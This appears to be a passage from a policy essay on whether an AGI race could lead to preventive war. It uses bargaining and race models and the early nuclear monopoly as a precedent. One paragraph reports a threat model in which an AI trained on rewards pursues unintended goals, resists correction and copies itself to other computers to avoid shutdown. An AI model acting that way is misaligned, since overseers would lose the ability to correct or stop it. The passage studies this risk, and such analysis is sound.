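If it waits, the most that the rival can give it today is the whole good, worth 1. From the next period, the rival will accept no less than it could expect from a war, which is (1 − q)/(1 − δ) − k. The remainder, q/(1 − δ) + k, is the most that the leader can hope for from then on, and today it is worth δ times that amount. The best deal that both sides would keep is therefore worth 1 + δ[q/(1 − δ) + k] to the leader. After multiplying both values by 1 − δ and rearranging, the leader prefers war to this deal when:

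p − δq > (1 − δ)(1 + c + δk)

The left side increases with the shift in power, and the right side increases with the costs of war. The rival's cost matters too, because a rival with more to lose from fighting will concede more to avoid it. The condition is a special case of a general rule in Powell that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two parties would save by not fighting.

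In the following examples, δ is 0.9, so the good is worth 10 in total. The leader's chance of winning today is 0.7, and war reduces the rival's payoff by 1.

| Case | p − δq | (1 − δ)(1 + c + δk) | War now | Best deal | Worst deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, cheap war (q = 0.3, c = 1) | 0.43 | 0.29 | 6 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Large shift, costly war (q = 0.3, c = 5) | 0.43 | 0.69 | 2 | 4.6 | 1 |
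| Small shift, cheap war (q = 0.6, c = 1) | 0.16 | 0.29 | 6 | 7.3 | 5.5 |

The leader attacks if it expects a large shift in power toward its rival and small losses from war. For example, it might believe that AGI was about to reverse the military balance, and that it could defeat its rival with losses worth a tenth of what was at stake. The leader would then do better to fight even if the rival handed over everything today and conceded as much as it credibly could afterwards.

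When the cost of war rises to 5, half the value of the good, there is a deal the leader would prefer to war, even though AGI would reverse the balance just as completely. Such a deal exists whenever the cost is above 2.4. War between the United States and China might well cost far more than that. Nuclear weapons matter so much to the result because they raise the cost of war, even if they do nothing to slow the rival's progress in AI.

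With a small shift, AGI improves the rival's position but does not transform it, perhaps because armed forces adopt it slowly or the other side finds countermeasures. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* supports this assumption. It argues that first-mover advantages in war are smaller than people tend to expect, because armed forces respond to their opponents and AGI would meet many of the obstacles that already prevent decisive victories between great powers. With the other numbers unchanged, the leader attacks only if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 0.46.

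Even if there is a deal the leader could accept, the rival may not offer it. In Fearon's own version of the model, the rising state makes all the demands, and once it is strong it leaves the other side barely enough to prevent a war. What the leader would then get, shown in the last column of the table, is less than the value of attacking in all three cases. In the case of a costly war, the leader would have nothing after the first period, because it would rather give up the good than fight for it at bad odds. However, if the outcome fell halfway between the best and worst deals, the leader would accept it in both cases where the condition favours peace. Whether there is a war may thus depend on how the states expect to share the benefits of avoiding one, which is hard for either to predict.

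The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the leader's chance of winning fell from 0.7 to 0.3 in four equal steps, it could accept a deal at every step. Powell's rule gives this result because the rival's prospects would improve by at most 0.7 in any step, less than the 2 that the two sides would save by not fighting. If the whole fall took place in one period, the improvement would be 3.4, which is more than that saving. A rival that needed years to absorb AGI into its economy and armed forces would therefore be much less alarming than one that could use it within months, as it might in cyber operations.

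In this model, a more patient leader is more likely to go to war, because it bears the losses of war at once and receives most of the benefit later. If δ, which measures patience, fell to 0.5 in the case of a large shift and a war with small losses, attacking would be worth only 0.4 to the leader, compared with 1.8 for the best deal. A president who cared mainly about the next election would therefore have less reason to start a preventive war over AGI than one who cared about the next century.

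### What counts as a high cost

The costs of war in the model are relative to what is at stake, as Fearon notes about his own model. The same number of deaths could therefore count as a cost of 5 in a trade dispute and 1 in a struggle for national survival. A government that came to believe AGI would confer a decisive strategic advantage would be more inclined to attack, because it would expect a larger shift in power and would see the cost of war as smaller relative to the stakes.

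*Against racing to AGI* (2025) includes preventive war among the dangers of a race because states that think AGI would give them a major advantage have an incentive to fight to keep it from their adversaries. The paper also questions whether the race has a single winner, since a state that controlled its own AGI would still face other catastrophic risks from it, such as misuse. A government that accepted this would see less to gain from winning, so it could justify only a less damaging war.

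Powell has a version of the model in which war destroys a fraction d of the good itself. A very patient state whose chance of winning is about to fall by Δ then fights if Δ(1 − d) > d. If the fall is 0.4, as in the examples above, the state fights only if war would destroy less than about 29 per cent of the good. If war would destroy half or more, no shift in power is large enough to make the state fight. A full nuclear exchange would destroy well over half of almost anything states dispute, so a government that expected one could justify attacking only if it thought its prospects without a war were nearly as bad as annihilation.

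He also describes a reason for war that does not depend on a sudden shift. Deterring a rival costs money every year that the rival remains a threat. If those costs add up to more than the expected cost of trying to eliminate the threat, a state may prefer to fight. In AI, the costs of deterrence might include defences against new weapons and constant upgrades to keep pace with the rival's models. The richer state could then be tempted to end even a stable contest. This reasoning holds only if a war would end the contest, but a defeated industrial power could presumably return to AI research after a few years.

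The main model makes the same assumption when it lets the winner keep the good for ever, but most preventive action would only delay the rival. If the two states share the good in proportion to their chances of winning, the leader's share is 0.7 before the rival catches up and 0.3 afterwards. Delaying that change by one period gains the leader 0.4 next period, which is worth 0.36 today. A raid that reduces the leader's payoff by 1 must therefore delay the rival by at least four periods to be worthwhile, while a trade restriction that reduces it by 0.2 needs to delay the rival by only one. With these numbers, a leader would try restrictions long before considering a raid.

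AGI differs from most technologies here because delaying a rival by a few months might give the leader enough time to reach superintelligence before the rival has AGI. If superintelligence then gave the leader a decisive advantage, those months would be worth far more than calculated. If it did not, the leader would have spent resources on the delay and antagonised its rival for little benefit.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

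The argument so far assumes that the leader knows when its rival will catch up and how much difference that will make. In reality, the leader would have to guess. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts in power result from a state's decision to invest in its military, which its adversary may be able to see. The paper finds that peace prevails if the adversary can see the investment, because the threat of a preventive war deters the state from investing. If the adversary can't see it, a state may be tempted to build up its strength in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a buildup. The paper illustrates the argument with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

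In the case of a large shift and a cheap war, attacking is worth 1.4 more to the leader than the best deal if the rival is about to make the jump. If the rival is standing still, the leader could get a deal worth 8, and attacking would leave it 2 worse off. The leader should therefore attack only if it thinks the chance of a jump is above 59 per cent. If the attack costs the leader half as much, the threshold falls to 44 per cent. A cheaper means of attack can thus lead a state to strike a rival that it thinks is probably standing still.

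A government can watch for a rival's large data centres and chip purchases, but it may know little about a better algorithm until somebody uses it. Redactions like those in METR's assessment of Anthropic make a laboratory even harder to judge from abroad. Debs and Monteiro's distinction between growth and military investment is also difficult to apply, because companies build AI for commercial reasons and the same work also brings military gains. A threat of war might deter a secret weapons programme, but it is much less likely to persuade a country to give up its most promising industry.

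Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), study a state that sees its rival's efforts and progress imperfectly over time. The state can wait while it thinks success is distant, but has more reason to attack as success seems closer. In the same case of a large shift and a war that does little damage, the leader could wait one more period and then attack if the rival had not broken through. If the rival concedes the whole good in the meantime, waiting is better as long as the chance of a breakthrough is below about 22 per cent. If the rival concedes only 0.7 of it, the limit is below 6 per cent. Concessions can therefore give the rival more time, which is also a reason for a suspicious leader to distrust them.

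A state building a nuclear weapon has to produce enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors and spies know what to look for. AGI has no agreed threshold. If an intelligence explosion took the rival from apparently harmless to clearly dangerous within one period, the leader might never have the evidence while it still had time to act. It would have to either act early on weak evidence or accept the risk.

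Uncertainty can also restrain a leader. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift, and instead has them estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. A government that judged a rival by its record might see steady progress and feel no need to attack. With AI this could be a mistake, because an intelligence explosion would break from past trends. That mistake might still keep the peace when a well-informed leader would have been most tempted to fight.

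Better intelligence about a rival does not always reduce the risk of war. Powell observes that in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. In Debs and Monteiro's model, transparency prevents war because it lets the threat of war deter the rival from investing. But a leader that learned the investment had already succeeded, and that its rival would have AGI within weeks, could be more dangerous than one that still had doubts.

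### Keeping a monopoly and preventing one

The most direct application of this theory to AI comes from RAND. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the development of AGI might tempt states to go to war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables in their framework:

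- The expected shift in the balance of power, whose size and speed the model above captures through p and q.
- The effectiveness of preventive strategies, which includes whether an attack would settle the matter or only cause a delay.
- The costs of those strategies, including the risk of escalation.
- How inevitable conflict with the rival seems, where conflict may mean war or excessive demands by a rival that has become stronger.

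The simple model takes the last of these as given because it assumes that the dispute will continue. A leader that expected good relations with its rival would have little at stake and little reason to attack, however quickly the rival was advancing. Changes in political relations between Washington and Beijing could therefore alter the incentive to attack even if the technology stayed the same.

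In the RAND analysis, an attack is most likely if political leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. Slow diffusion makes an attack less likely because a state that is behind has time to catch up, which agrees with the earlier calculation about gradual shifts. Clark takes the passage to mean that a state is more likely to attack if it is ahead and believes in the technology. But the "leaders" in the sentence he quotes are heads of government, and the beliefs it describes could alarm a state that was behind at least as much as one that was ahead.

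Those beliefs alone would not be enough. According to the RAND paper, a government might take the gamble if it expected the shift to leave it defenseless against enemies intent on destroying it, and believed it could prevent this by force without starting an equally ruinous general war. Both are hard to believe about a rival with a large nuclear arsenal, because a rival so dangerous that it must be stopped would probably retaliate.

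Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios in which pressure to act preventively might lead to war, and judge the probability low in absolute terms. More surprisingly, they find that war seems more likely to start because a state that has AGI wants to remain the only one than because a state fears its rival will get AGI first. This comparison would hold even if the chances were only 2 per cent and 1 per cent.

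A later version of the working paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes its comparison about preventive attacks rather than preventive war. Its framework likewise covers pressures for preventive military action rather than the risk of war. It still concludes that war is unlikely. The new wording fits the subject better, because a state might bomb a data centre without intending a war, and its victim might not respond in kind. A low probability of war therefore need not imply an equally low probability of a limited strike.

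In the model, a state's incentive to attack depends mainly on how far it expects its chance of winning to fall. The greater strength of a state with a monopoly on AGI therefore does little to explain the asymmetry. A monopolist's chance of winning might fall from 0.9 to 0.5 when its rival catches up, while a laggard's might fall from 0.5 to 0.1 when the other state pulls ahead. If war reduces each side's payoff by 1, attacking is worth 1.6 more to the monopolist than the best deal, and 1.2 more to the laggard. Both would attack, mainly because each expects its chance of winning to fall by 0.4.

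A difference in costs has a much greater effect. If AGI helped the monopolist protect itself from retaliation, its cost of war might stay at 1 while the laggard's rose to 3. The monopolist would still attack, but a deal could give the laggard 2.8, compared with 2 from war. Better cyber weapons could also make the monopolist's attacks more effective, and might let it attack without bombing anything.

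The monopolist would also have seen in its own laboratories what AGI could do, whereas a laggard would have to go to war over a technology that did not yet exist. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, and they think this complacency may reduce the risk of preventive war. It would be much less likely to restrain a government that had its own AGI.

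The two states also fear decline at different times. Before anyone has AGI, the lagging state expects to lose ground if the leader gets it first. Once the leader has AGI, its advantage is at its peak, and it expects to lose ground when its rival gets AGI too. The lagging state's best opportunity to attack therefore comes earlier, when there is less evidence that AGI matters and less agreement about who will get it. If the two governments disagree about who is gaining, both may believe they are declining at the same time.

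One reason to doubt the asymmetry is that the laggard may have more to lose. If the monopoly ends, the leader returns to roughly the balance of power that existed before AGI, but if the monopoly lasts, the laggard may lose its independence. Suppose the laggard expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.5 to zero. Even with losses of 3 from fighting, war is then worth 2 to the laggard and the best deal only 1.9, so it would attack, which shows that a small change in what the laggard fears is enough to remove the asymmetry.

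Unlike the laggard, the monopolist can also try to win the race to superintelligence outright. If its lead is too short for that, perhaps only three months, it may not have time to confirm how close the rival is, agree on a response and carry it out. Burdette and Demelash's finding therefore applies best to a leader that has enough time to defend its monopoly but not enough to be sure of winning the race.

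Nuclear weapons weaken the case further. The monopolist can attack at low risk only if AGI has reduced its rival's ability to retaliate. If Fearon is right about deterrence, the monopolist would face almost the same risk as the laggard. Even if Pimpale is right, the monopolist would need years to build the necessary systems, and during those years the rival would have more reason to attack than the monopolist. The United States was in a similar position to the leader's when it had a nuclear monopoly after 1945, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly.

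Others think the danger is greater, or that more of it comes from the laggard. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also starts from Fearon's theory and finds a significant risk of what it calls pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. The theory is consistent with either judgement because it describes the conditions for war but not how likely they are. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that appears harmless. But they add that either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, rather than let the other gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the other side's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The laggard would then have the evidence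 it had lacked, but probably very little time to act on it.

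## How the danger of losing control changes the incentive

The calculations about preventive war assumed that a state with AGI can use it as it likes. A state that loses control of its AI wins nothing, and its rival suffers too. Nuclear weapons did not pose this problem, because a bomb has no aims of its own. A superintelligence might act against its owner's wishes, and in that case a state that had stayed out of the race would be no safer than the one that built it.

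Rendall and colleagues explain how developers could lose control of an AI system even if they meant well. Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but learn little from this about why the system behaves that way. Many goals could produce the same good behaviour in training, then lead to different behaviour once the system was in use. More resources and protection from being switched off would help the system achieve almost any of those goals, so it might resist correction and copy itself to other computers before anyone shut it down. Experts disagree about how likely this is. In the 2023 survey of AI specialists, 40 per cent saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

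A government that took this danger seriously might slow down, or it might try harder to stop a less careful rival. Several formal models of such a race give different results.

### Giving up safety to stay ahead

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race in which safety slows a team down. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is subtracted from its capability. The team with the highest result wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. "Enmity" is how much a team minds a rival's safe success, from 0, where it is as good as the team's own, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

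Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If enmity is 1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.3, because otherwise the follower could win by dropping its own precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the follower is less willing to risk disaster to win, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

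A leader in this model could therefore make the race safer by holding its rival back, but only if this did not raise enmity too much. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. If sanctions or sabotage widened the lead to 0.3 but raised enmity to 1, its safety level would fall to 0.3.

The model leaves out two things that matter to governments. It never treats disaster as worse than total defeat, though human extinction presumably would be. It also places every team in the race from the start, so it cannot show when a state would prefer to stay out.

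### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models when a country would choose to race. Two countries decide at the same time whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate, which means putting less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, less than one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

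A country whose rival keeps to the baseline gains by accelerating if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of being first, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.2 and c is 10. The left side is then 24, and a country can expect these payoffs:

| Its own choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
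| Baseline | 60 | 26 |
| Accelerate | 74 | 50 |

Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if neither had accelerated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each gain by betraying the other.

If c is above 24, a country whose rival holds back does better by holding back too. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, because mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate, however large c is, because it loses c either way. With c at 1,000, racing against a rival that races is worth −940, and holding back is worth −964.

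This result assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. In the example, a country would do better to hold back, even against a racing rival, if its own acceleration added more than 24 to the cost. That seems quite possible if the cost is human extinction and two reckless projects are more likely to cause it than one.

In another version, development continues over many rounds, and the countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Suppose each country must stick to one pace throughout, and the other numbers are as in the table. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round, mutual restraint is stable as long as the baseline pace earns at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference must be at least 14. Restraint therefore becomes harder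 to sustain as AGI gets closer. It may already be hard, because better models attract customers, so accelerating probably earns more than the baseline pace even before AGI arrives.

Countries that can change their pace of AI development may also deter each other from accelerating by threatening to accelerate permanently in response. This requires each country to detect when the other speeds up, and the threat stops being effective if AGI is likely to arrive before the retaliation does any harm.

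### Why a shared catastrophe may give no reason to wait

Investors usually have more reason to delay an irreversible project if it might bring a large loss, because they can learn more while they wait. Real options theory, a branch of finance, puts a value on that delay. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that this value disappears if a rival's failure would do as much harm as one's own.

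In his model, two states can deploy AGI at a cost of I. With probability π it is safe, and in a winner-takes-all race it is then worth V to the state that deployed it and nothing to the other. If it is unsafe, both states lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Following: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it does not affect the difference between them, which is πV − I. Suppose that π is 0.8, V is 100, I is 10 and D is 500. Deploying first is worth −30 and following is worth −100, so a state will deploy even though it expects a loss. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the payoffs would be −130 and −200, and the state would still deploy.

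With D at 500, AGI would have to be worth more than 137.5 to justify deployment on its own merits, but a state that fears coming second will deploy once AGI is worth 12.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this region because it raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that refrains from attacking can expect to survive. Waiting is then worth roughly 0, so the same gamble, worth −30, would be a bad choice. But his conclusion about AGI depends on assuming that if one state does not deploy, the other will. If each were confident that neither would deploy, waiting would be worth 0 here too. Tan justifies the assumption by saying that his model describes a race already under way, whereas RAND's describes the decision to start one. The models are closer than this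 suggests, because in both, a country that expects its rival to race should race too, however terrible the catastrophe.

A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a stronger incentive to go first. If it thinks the rival's AGI has only a 0.7 probability of being safe, following is worth −150, and going first is better by 120 instead of 70. Tan calls the extra 50 a "saviour premium". This premium increases with the size of the catastrophe, so the governments most afraid of losing control may be the most eager to win. He expects a limited AI disaster to have the same effect, unless it leads states to change the rewards of the race.

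The model does not include preventive action, but it suggests why a leader might want it. The catastrophe does not affect whether a state would rather be first or second, but it greatly affects whether the state should let its rival deploy at all. In the last example, a state that could keep its rival from deploying, and then waited itself, would get 0 instead of −30, so prevention should be worth up to 30 to it. Its rival may reason the same way, since each can believe it is the more careful one.

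Sharing the benefits would weaken the incentive to go first, but the share would have to be large. With the original numbers, the follower would have to receive about 48 per cent of the benefits before the leader would wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two states together.

### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. Their model has four variables:

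- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead, with 0 meaning that the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, if a safe defeat is as good as a safe win, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, is relative to the value of a safe win, which is 1. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead in capability guarantees victory.

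Each state either pauses, which removes all risk, or races, which makes it faster but leaves a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Let P be its chance of winning when both follow the same policy, and s the chance that a racing winner keeps control, here 0.85. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause when:

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1, where B = (1 − s)/σ

If its rival races, it does better to pause when:

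C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

The following table shows how harmful losing control must be before a state would pause in a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1. With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states follow the same policy.

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, when level | 1.6 | 8.9 |
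| Leader, ahead by 0.2 | Any cost | 1.4 |
| Follower, behind by 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If the states are level and the cost is 2, both will pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both will race. Roussel and colleagues call this a world of trust. If one state is ahead by 0.2 and the cost is still 2, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, but the follower races because it would almost certainly lose if both were careful. The follower overtakes the leader 38 per cent of the time, which makes the chance of catastrophe about 6 per cent. That is better than the 15 per cent chance when both race, but worse than a mutual pause, which would have been possible with a smaller gap.

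A leader that gains a modest lead by holding its rival back may thus make the rival less willing to pause. But if the gap in this model grows to 0.5, the follower's gamble hardly ever succeeds, and the chance of catastrophe falls below half a per cent.

The thresholds depend heavily on the other variables. When the states are level, a fall in W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable from 1.6 to 0.8. Fearon's doubts about decisive advantage are therefore also a reason to expect restraint. Greater uncertainty also lowers the threshold, because neither state can be confident of winning a race. The 15 per cent risk is a judgement based on surveys of experts. If the risk were only 5 per cent, the threshold would rise to 2.9.

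The word "pause" is somewhat misleading, because when both states pause in this model, one of them still wins and gets superintelligence with no risk. Under a real moratorium nobody would get it, and even very careful development would probably leave some risk. The model better describes a choice between careful and careless development, and it might make the careful option look better than it is.

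### Where the models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether one state's caution does any good while its rival races.

| Model | Does caution by one state reduce the danger if its rival races? | Does a worse catastrophe encourage restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Yes, if the cautious state wins | The model fixes how bad a disaster is |
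| Abraham and colleagues | No | Yes, if the rival also holds back |
| Tan | No | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, if the cautious state wins | Yes, and if it is bad enough, even against a racing rival |

The assumption that caution helps is more realistic for a leader, because the state most likely to build superintelligence first has a large influence on how dangerous that first system is. A follower with little chance of winning can't reduce the danger much by being careful, so Tan's assumption may suit it better. A leader and a follower could therefore agree about the risk and still draw different conclusions from it.

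### Whether a lead buys time for safety

The usual safety argument for staying ahead is that a leader can slow down without falling behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the United States could "cash in" part of its lead by doing extra safety work during an intelligence explosion, and then use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January 2026 essay that democracies must outpace autocracies but move carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. His proposals included controls on chip exports to China, which would also protect his company from competition.

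The race models partly support this argument. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader uses its lead to take more safety precautions. Tan expects a leader to stop worrying about being overtaken and become more cautious if reliable monitoring shows that its rival is far from being able to deploy AGI. A leader that only hopes it is ahead would still worry. The same monitoring could be dangerous near the end of the race, because a follower that learned the leader was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system.

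How much a lead improves safety depends on how the leader got it. Tan assumes that the chance of failure falls by a constant proportion with each month of safety research. If a year of research leaves a 20 per cent chance of failure, another three months, roughly the current lag of the best open-weight model, would reduce it to 13 per cent. But if the leader gained those three months by racing, and so had only nine months for safety research, the chance of failure would be 30 per cent, and using the whole lead for safety research would only bring it back to 20. Slowing the rival does not use up the leader's own research time, so the argument supports export controls better than it supports racing.

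In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of this research consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, which is of little value unless the developer can stop if it is. Faster progress also gives researchers less time to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it, and competition draws people and computers away from safety work.

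Advocates of racing have a good reply, which the paper sets out. Researchers may need very capable systems to learn how to control them, and those systems could do much of the research. A month of safety work with AGI might then achieve as much as many months without it. On this view, a leader should hurry to AGI, then use its lead to proceed cautiously before superintelligence, when caution would help most. However, the leader would have to stop racing just when its AI was advancing fastest and its rival had most reason to panic.

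Even a successful pause might not be enough, because preventing misuse, or agreeing terms that keep the losing state from going to war, depends on laws and negotiations that AI cannot speed up much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that a state must keep control of its AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage from it. An intelligence explosion might widen the leader's lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely, so that advantage is worth less than it appears.

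### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, they argue that a race increases the dangers of war between great powers, loss of control, and the undermining of liberal democracy. Other states would have reason to attack the likely winner, and whoever controlled the winning AI might no longer need the consent of their own citizens. This argument is hardest to answer for people who believe most strongly in a decisive advantage, because the dangers of war and tyranny grow with the size of that advantage.

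Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which both states would rather refrain than race, but neither wants to refrain alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same view by changing the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. They start with 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower a mutual race to 1 because of its risks, lower racing alone to 3 because it may not bring dominance, and raise mutual restraint to 5 because of the benefits of cooperation. Only the order of these numbers matters, and it depends on their judgement that winning is worth less, and cooperation more, than advocates of racing believe.

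A supporter of racing could accept all these changes and still favor racing, because if the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, but they reply that this is never certain and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. They also suggest that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, and if a second racer adds to the danger, a state might do better to hold back even when its rival races.

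Rendall and colleagues organise their case around three risks to the United States, which are that it might lose the race, that it might provoke a war, and that humanity might lose control of AI. The risk of losing is a weak objection to racing, because a state that drops out while its rival continues is even more likely to lose. It matters if the race draws in a rival that would otherwise have moved slowly, which is how they see China. RAND, in its analysis of preventive attack, judged war unlikely, although the damage would be enormous. Loss of control is the hardest risk for a leading state to accept, because winning the race would not protect it from that risk.

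They also question whether Aschenbrenner's plan would work even if the United States won. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American terms or be weak enough to be disarmed without unacceptable losses. The winner would also have to want a safety regime, but they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is under control. Aschenbrenner's best answer is that an American lead at least makes it possible to slow down without handing the decision to China, though this advantage depends on a government willing to use it.

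The danger of losing control also gives a leader a reason to help its rival. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would harm the United States too. A leader in AI could share its safety methods for the same reason. But a method that makes AI do what its owner wants may also make it more useful as a weapon. A leader that feared an obedient Chinese superintelligence more than an uncontrolled one would keep such methods secret.

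## The American nuclear monopoly and the rivals it did not stop

The United States was the only state with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949. Its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them too, but never used force to prevent it. In 1963 and 1964 American leaders considered attacking China's nuclear programme, but they let China test its bomb. These two cases are the closest precedents for a state that has AGI and expects a rival to follow.

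### Secrecy, uranium and a small stockpile

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, tried to prolong the monopoly by keeping uranium away from other countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a trust to buy high-grade ore, most of which came from the Belgian Congo. In March 1945 American bombers wrecked a uranium plant at Oranienburg, near Berlin, because Groves did not want Soviet troops to capture it. Congress passed a law in 1946 that stopped officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

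These measures delayed the Soviet Union less than Groves hoped. Soviet scientists found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, which may have saved them a year, and mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied more. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was a close copy.

American officials disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, warned that a capable country could catch up in three or four years, while Groves thought it might take twenty. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) put the earliest date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most likely date at mid-1953. It repeated this forecast in a report dated 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

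The American stockpile was small for most of the monopoly. The U.S. government later declassified the American figures below, and the Soviet figures are outside estimates.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

About 70 per cent of the bombs the United States had in 1949 were less than about a year old, so its arsenal became formidable only as the monopoly ended. The early bombs were also hard to use because they weighed around 10,000 pounds and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, only the largest bombers could carry them.

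Even a large attack might not have won a war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a study that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, received in 1949. The study concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but might unite the population and make it more willing to fight. Planners also believed that the Soviet army could overrun much of Western Europe.

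### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up its monopoly by agreement. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and carry out inspections. Under his plan, no state could use its United Nations Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

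Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks, then work out the controls. In December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

Each proposal required one side to take the greater risk first. Baruch's would have had the Soviet Union open its territory and halt its own work while the Americans still had bombs and might decide to keep them. Gromyko's would have had the Americans give up their advantage before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. This was a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes, made worse by secrecy. But a better order of steps might not have helped, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945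 to build a bomb and probably wanted one whatever the terms.

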